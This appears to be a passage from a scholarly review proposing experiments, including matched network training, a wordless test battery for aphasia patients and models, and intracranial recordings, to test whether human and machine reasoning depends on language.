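Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, used brain scans of 32 people who had played six simple video games in the scanner. The researchers gave frames from each person's game to models that accept images, and used the models' hidden states to predict brain activity. Without any written instruction, the correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.029 over the whole cortex for one type of model, compared with 0.013 and 0.005 for two systems built to play such games. Instructions to analyse the game or choose a move improved the predictions, and the improvement was about twice as large in frontal, parietal and movement-planning areas as in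 early visual areas.

These correlations are tiny, partly because they include the many parts of the cortex that have little to do with the games. Oota and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses a move. Its hidden states tended to match the players' brain activity less well during the written reasoning than when it gave the move. One might have expected the opposite if the players had been reasoning in sentences. But the difference was only a trend, and these games may depend more on quick reactions than on inference that a person would put into words.

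## Experiments that would separate the claims

Most of the evidence so far can be explained in more than one way, either because the problems were presented as text or because the people and models already knew a language. A decisive experiment would pose problems without words and change one role of language at a time. It would also need to test specific claims, because almost any result is compatible with "language sometimes helps". The table therefore uses strong versions of three claims: general inference requires words and grammar, words extend long reasoning more than other notes would, and language teaches abstractions that similar amounts of other data would not. Each cell gives a result that would count against the corresponding claim.

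| Experiment | Against the medium claim | Against the working-notes claim | Against the learning claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched networks trained with and without language | A network without language reasons across domains | Nothing, if no network writes out steps | Equal scores on abstract wordless tasks | Lupyan and his co-authors; detailed controls new here |
| One wordless battery for people with aphasia, people in a scanner and ablated models | Normal inference without grammar | Losing words does no more harm on long problems than on short ones | Nothing | New here, from existing parts |
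| Written and latent steps at equal compute, with varying amounts of language learned | Nothing, since hidden states may encode words | Words work no better than other notes | Latent reasoning does not improve with more language | Wang's controls; varying the language is new here |
| Recordings inside the skull | Inference without activity in the language network | Equal success on long problems with and without traces of words | Nothing | Kean and colleagues suggest the method; the task is new here |
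| Tests of people who gain language late | Normal inference before any language | Nothing clear | Language brings no gain on abstract tasks | New here |

A result that refutes a claim about models does not refute the same claim about people, or vice versa, but either result could refute the claim that the two share a substrate.

### Training networks with and without language

Lupyan and his co-authors ask whether it is a coincidence that recent advances in AI came from training on language. They write that the most direct way to find out is to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on nonlinguistic data. If language isn't necessary, both should do equally well on nonlinguistic versions of the tasks. They expect nonlinguistic data to be enough for the kinds of intelligence that animals have, and usually better than language. But they predict that networks without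 language would struggle to make analogies, understand other minds in a sophisticated way, and learn a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

The proposed comparison between a text-only network and a video network is only an outline, and one problem is that a text-only network can't watch a film. The comparison would therefore mix up the effect of language with the effect of a familiar format. It would be fairer to train every network on the same silent video, then give one more video, another text, and a third symbols generated by rules, such as the automata and formal derivations that researchers have already trained networks on before text. The third network is included because text might help merely by being orderly.

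Compute is the easier thing to match. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

so networks of equal size that train on equally many tokens use about the same amount. Matching information is harder because, as Rothschild stresses, a sentence reports an event in far fewer bits than a video does. With equal numbers of tokens, the text network would learn about far more events. With equal numbers of events, it would get hardly any text. Neither choice is neutral, so the experiment needs both versions. If text helped only when the tokens were equal, the likely reason would be that it covers more of the world, and more video might do the same job. If text still helped when it only described events in the shared video, words would be adding something that the footage alone did not teach.

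*Beyond Language Modeling* reports about half of such an experiment. It compared a network trained on 520 billion tokens of text with networks trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. Networks that also trained on raw video were slightly better at predicting one collection of text. However, the mixed networks trained on twice as many tokens, and the comparison included no network trained without text.

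Language can also reach the supposedly wordless network through captions, category labels, and the writing that often appears in pictures. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained image networks without captions on the web images used for a method that learns from captions. With enough data and large enough models, the networks without captions caught up with that method even on reading text and charts, and a higher share of images containing text was especially helpful for this. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reports that networks can learn relations between word meanings without captions. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) trained models on pictures of document pages, which are full of language, and this improved scientific reasoning more than training on text from the same documents.

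Researchers would therefore have to remove speech, signing and visible writing from the video. They should also avoid choosing clips by searching their captions, because that sorts the footage by verbal categories. After training, they could show the network the written word "dog" and a photograph of a dog. If its hidden states for the two are more alike than for unrelated pairs, the training data still contained language.

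The matched networks should face tasks that none of them was trained on, each explained by a few demonstrations. Success on one kind of puzzle is weak evidence of general reasoning, because a network can learn that kind by practising it. *TACIT* (2026) describes a network that learned to solve mazes from images alone, and *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reviews small networks and vision systems that do well on ARC's coloured grids. *Can machines reason non-verbally?* (2026) defines non-verbal reasoning as generating, evaluating and iteratively refining solutions without language, which excludes anything a network can answer immediately. The battery also needs tasks on which text should help little. Path-finding is a good candidate, since language models have consistent gaps in physical and spatial knowledge, according to Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues in *The role of language in human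 and machine intelligence*.

A wordless version of the boiler problem would suit all these experiments. Silent films show a machine with a flame, a wheel and a pipe. In some, the wheel turns whenever the flame burns, and sometimes when the wind blows. In others, with the flame out of view, the pipe glows red whenever the wheel turns, and sometimes when the sun shines on it. In the test, the viewer sees only the pipe and chooses between a picture of the flame burning, a picture of it out and a sign for "can't tell". If the pipe is grey, the flame must be out. If it is red, the right choice is "can't tell". The viewer never sees the flame and the pipe together before the test, so she can't answer just by remembering past pairings. Researchers can make the chain longer by adding parts to the machine. In control films, the flame stays visible and the viewer only has to report whether it is burning.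 The viewer has to learn the rules from examples, so researchers should check that she knows each rule before testing whether she can combine them.

Suppose the networks scored as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Training on top of the shared video | Finding a path, per cent | Flame-and-pipe films, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| More video | 70 | 40 |
| Rule-generated symbols | 71 | 48 |
| Text | 72 | 66 |

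Text beats symbols by 18 points on the films but by only 1 point on paths. The interaction is

(66 − 48) − (72 − 71) = 17 points.

This pattern would support the learning claim. If the text network had scored 90 on paths, the interaction would be (66 − 48) − (90 − 71) = −1. Text would then be better training material in general, with no special benefit for abstraction. Single runs are unreliable, so the researchers would have to train each network several times. If scores had a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and the four averages were independent, five runs of each network would give the interaction a standard error of about √(4 × 5² / 5) ≈ 4.5 points. An interaction of 17 points would then be very unlikely to arise by chance.

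The learning claim would be seriously weakened if the network with more video matched the text network on the films, on analogies and on false beliefs. The medium claim for models would be too, since that network would be reasoning without words. A failure to match the text network would be harder to interpret, because the cause might be the lack of language, too little video or a poor design. If symbols worked as well as text, language would be only one source of the abstractions. Text also contains code and mathematics, so another network should train on prose alone. Adding text could also hide a benefit by making parts of the video redundant. Xie and Alanwar found that a robot-control model never learned a visual cue that identified its task in every training frame, because the written instruction already identified the task.

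Nobody appears to have run the full experiment by late 2026. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* offers the nearest comparison. It froze a 5-billion-parameter video generator and a 4-billion-parameter language model, then trained similar small add-ons for each. The video model received puzzles as images and the language model received them as text. With two attempts, the video model solved 16.75 per cent of ARC-AGI tasks and the language model 8 per cent. The video model also needed up to ten times fewer examples to learn to find short paths, while the language model was better at finding checkmate in one move, probably because people write so much about chess. This is good evidence that text isn't the best preparation for every kind of reasoning. But the two models had not trained on matched data, and the video model had also learned from language, because it was trained to generate video from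 written descriptions.

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), simulated agents that also learned to predict verbal explanations mastered relational and causal tasks that agents otherwise struggled with. *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reviews similar cases in which descriptions during training improved performance on later tasks that involved no language. These results support the learning claim on a small scale, but the descriptions stated exactly what mattered in each task, which ordinary text seldom does.

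*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) comes close to the right control by comparing models trained to fill in missing pieces of text with models trained to do the same for protein sequences. The protein models scored at most 0.03 at predicting brain responses to language, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. The same comparison using reasoning tests instead of brain responses would be much more useful here.

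### One battery for patients, brain scans and models

Kean and colleagues gave the same rule-induction task to people in a scanner and to two men with aphasia. A shared set of tests would extend the comparison to models and add the kinds of reasoning their puzzles left out. It would include the flame-and-pipe films, with short and long chains, and the films by Martín-Salguero and colleagues in which a viewer works out which object is in a cup. To test Carruthers's claim about combining domains, another film could show the wheel breaking while the machine's owner is out of the room. The viewer would then predict whether she expects the pipe to be warm, which requires knowledge of both the machine and her beliefs.

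All participants would get their instructions through demonstrations. Scientists already instruct infants and animals this way, as an interview in Scientific American explains, and have done so with people who have severe aphasia. The patients' scores on control films would show whether they had understood the task.

Researchers would locate each person's language network in the scanner and compare its responses to inference films and to control films. Neither kind of film contains sentences, so reading would not complicate the results as it did with the syllogisms. The battery should also include a wordless task that probably does involve language, to show that the method can detect its involvement. The picture stories in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* would be suitable because that experiment compared them directly with stories in Japanese Sign Language.

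The models would have to accept images. Researchers would ablate their language units until grammar failed about as badly as it does in the patients, a much larger loss than in the experiments by Han and colleagues. They should select the units with tasks that include "if" and "not", and ablate the same number of other units as a comparison. A model without its language units couldn't answer in words, so a small classifier would read its choice of picture from the hidden states. Training the classifier only on control films would prevent it from learning the inference itself.

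For patients and models alike, the important quantity is

loss specific to inference = loss on inference films − loss on control films.

If this were near zero after a severe loss of grammar, and the healthy language network responded no more to inference films than to controls, the medium claim would fail for these tasks. The long chains test the working-notes claim. If patients kept up on short chains but fell behind on long ones, the reason may be that they can't keep verbal notes. If pencil sketches closed the gap, the patients would need notes, but the notes wouldn't have to be verbal.

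A loss on both kinds of film would be ambiguous. A stroke may have damaged vision or attention, and an ablation may have damaged the model in general. Many models also learn about images through captions, so removing their language units could ruin their ability to process images. Even a clear result depends on the task measuring the same thing in each group. Sean Trott, a contributor to the symposium by Lupyan and colleagues, calls the risk that it doesn't "differential construct validity". A person might imagine the machine working, while a model matches the film to similar ones from its training. Testing new machines with unfamiliar parts and comparing which items each group gets wrong would help distinguish these possibilities.

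Parts of the battery exist, but no published study appears to have given the same wordless tasks to all three groups. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks have not been tested against brain responses, and they assigned some tasks to brain networks on general grounds.

### Written and latent steps at equal compute

Wang proposed a way to separate the content of written steps from hidden states and from plain extra computation. It compares six conditions, which the earlier pipe problem (3 boxes of 14 pipes, minus 5) can illustrate:

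1. The model solves the problem normally.
2. Researchers change something relevant in its written steps, such as "42" to "32".
3. They make an equally large change that doesn't matter, such as the colour of the boxes.
4. They change the hidden states that seem to carry the intermediate result.
5. They make a sham change of similar size to other hidden states.
6. They give the model extra computation without changing either the text or the hidden states.

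The researchers decide beforehand which pattern would favour which explanation. If relevant changes to the text have a much larger effect than irrelevant ones, the model is using the content of its writing. If the targeted change to hidden states has a larger effect than the sham change, the hidden states contained the result. If extra computation alone gives most of the benefit, the form of the steps hardly matters.

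In Wang's first comparison of methods with total compute held equal, latent methods scored highest on school mathematics, by 1.9 points, and extra computation scored highest on harder mathematics, by 3.4. Written steps scored highest on questions that required several documents, by 2.3 points, and no method was clearly best at programming. Wang had predicted this pattern, but had also designed the document questions so that success depended on a written plan, which makes the advantage of written steps there unsurprising.

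A new experiment proposed here would also vary how much language the model has learned, which none of these conditions changes. Researchers would train networks of equal size on the same number of tokens, with ordinary prose making up 0, 1, 10 or 90 per cent and video and rule-generated symbols making up the rest. All the networks would then learn to solve the same wordless problems using invented symbols or hidden states as notes, and those that knew enough language would also learn to use words as notes. The networks would need enough practice with the invented symbols to predict them as well as they predict words, because otherwise familiarity alone could favour words.

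If the networks that had learned more prose were no better at latent reasoning, the learning claim would fail for these problems. If words worked no better than invented symbols at equal compute, the claim that words make especially good notes would also fail. If the advantage of words grew with the share of prose, the result would be ambiguous, because networks that learn from more prose also get more practice at using words.

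Models that take the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) studied a model that runs its layers four times before each token, so each token takes about four times as much compute as in a model of the same size without loops. Latent and written reasoning can also need different numbers of steps for the same problem. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that latent reasoning can determine whether two points in a graph of n points are connected in a number of steps proportional to n, while written reasoning would need a number proportional to n². For 20 points, ignoring constants, that is 20 steps compared with 400. Researchers should therefore plot accuracy against total operations over a range of compute budgets.

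Several experiments have used parts of this design. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained the same small Qwen models with written steps, several kinds of latent steps and no steps. Its own latent method nearly matched written steps on school mathematics and handled longer sequences better on tasks that required tracking a changing state. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared systems with the same total number of latent tokens to test whether these tokens improve reasoning or mostly add compute. The base models in both experiments had already learned from text, so neither experiment could show what language contributed.

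In *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a model that already made one extra pass through its layers improved on all five reported tests when it also learned to write out its reasoning, in one case from 35.4 to 62.3 per cent. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains from looping and writing. When the two interact like this, comparing them could end without a winner, and it makes little sense to ask how much of the success is due to words.

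### Recording brief use of the language network

A rough calculation shows how fMRI could miss brief use of the language network, and so why Kean and colleagues suggest recording from inside the skull. Reading sentences added about 1.55 per cent to the language network's signal in their experiment. Suppose the network worked equally hard for 0.2 seconds of a 10-second puzzle. The average over the puzzle would rise by only

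1.55 × 0.2 / 10 ≈ 0.03 per cent,

a fifth of the increase for hard patterns, which was itself too small to be significant.

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and these electrodes can track brain activity from one millisecond to the next. Patients who volunteer could do a language localizer and then watch the flame-and-pipe films. Researchers would look for activity in language areas between the moment the pipe stays grey and the viewer's answer, and check that it is absent in control films. They could also train a decoder on sentences the patient reads, such as "the wheel isn't turning", and apply it to activity from that period.

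*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) showed that electrodes can detect words people were never asked to say to themselves. One participant memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode the direction at each place in the sequence from a speech-related part of the motor cortex better than chance. They could not when there was only one arrow, or when the participant had to remember a line drawing that required a similar series of movements. Telling the participant to memorise the arrows in words made the signal stronger. A second participant showed a weaker effect, and only while responding. In another task, two people counted coloured shapes, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted.

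This is good evidence that some people spontaneously use words as notes, but remembering arrows requires no inference. The electrodes were in the motor cortex, outside the language network, and all the participants had severe speech impairments from motor neurone disease or a stroke. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have recorded from the language network during wordless deduction.

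The medium claim would be very hard to defend if electrodes throughout the network responded to a single short sentence but not to the inference. But surgeons place electrodes for medical reasons, so they rarely cover the whole network in one person, and a lack of response at a few sites would prove little. Activity would also be ambiguous, since the viewer might reach the answer first and then put it into words. It would help to show that the activity began early, but disrupting the area at that moment would be a better test. The magnetic pulses that Coetzee and colleagues used have effects that last too long to target that moment. A brief current through the implanted electrodes, which surgeons already use to map language, could be timed to the inference. If the current stopped the patient from naming pictures but not from choosing the dead flame, the activity probably only reflected putting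 the answer into words.

### Learning from people who gain language late

Nobody can deliberately deprive people of language, as Lupyan and his co-authors note, and delaying a deaf child's access to it for comparison would be just as wrong. Researchers can still learn from people whose access to language has already been delayed, provided that they offer language teaching at once. Someone without a shared language can't read a consent form, so researchers would need to explain the study through deaf interpreters, relatives and gestures, and stop at any sign of reluctance.

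The first test would come at the start of the lessons. If adult homesigners solved the flame-and-pipe films as well as unschooled hearing adults, the medium claim would fail for this kind of inference, and so would the claim that people must learn it from language. Poor scores would be ambiguous, since these adults have missed years of conversation and teaching as well as grammar. Homesign also has some structure of its own, so good scores wouldn't show that people can make these inferences without any symbols.

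Comparing people before and after the lessons has a similar problem, because people who join a signing community gain teachers, friends and new experiences at the same time. Randomizing only the order of the lessons can help. Everyone would start learning straight away, but half would learn signs for "if" and "unless" first, and the other half would learn exact number signs first. After a few months they would swap. Both groups would see the same wordless demonstrations of machines and counted sets from the beginning, so that only the signs differed.

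The learning claim predicts that people who learned "if" before numbers would improve first on the films, while those who learned numbers before "if" would improve first at matching sets. If both groups improved equally on both tasks, conversation or practice would better explain the improvement. If neither improved, the signs might not teach the abstraction, or the learners might have started too late in life to benefit fully. Few people would be eligible, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

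Existing studies of late learners mostly concern numbers, small quantities and false beliefs, so the logic of "if" remains largely untested.
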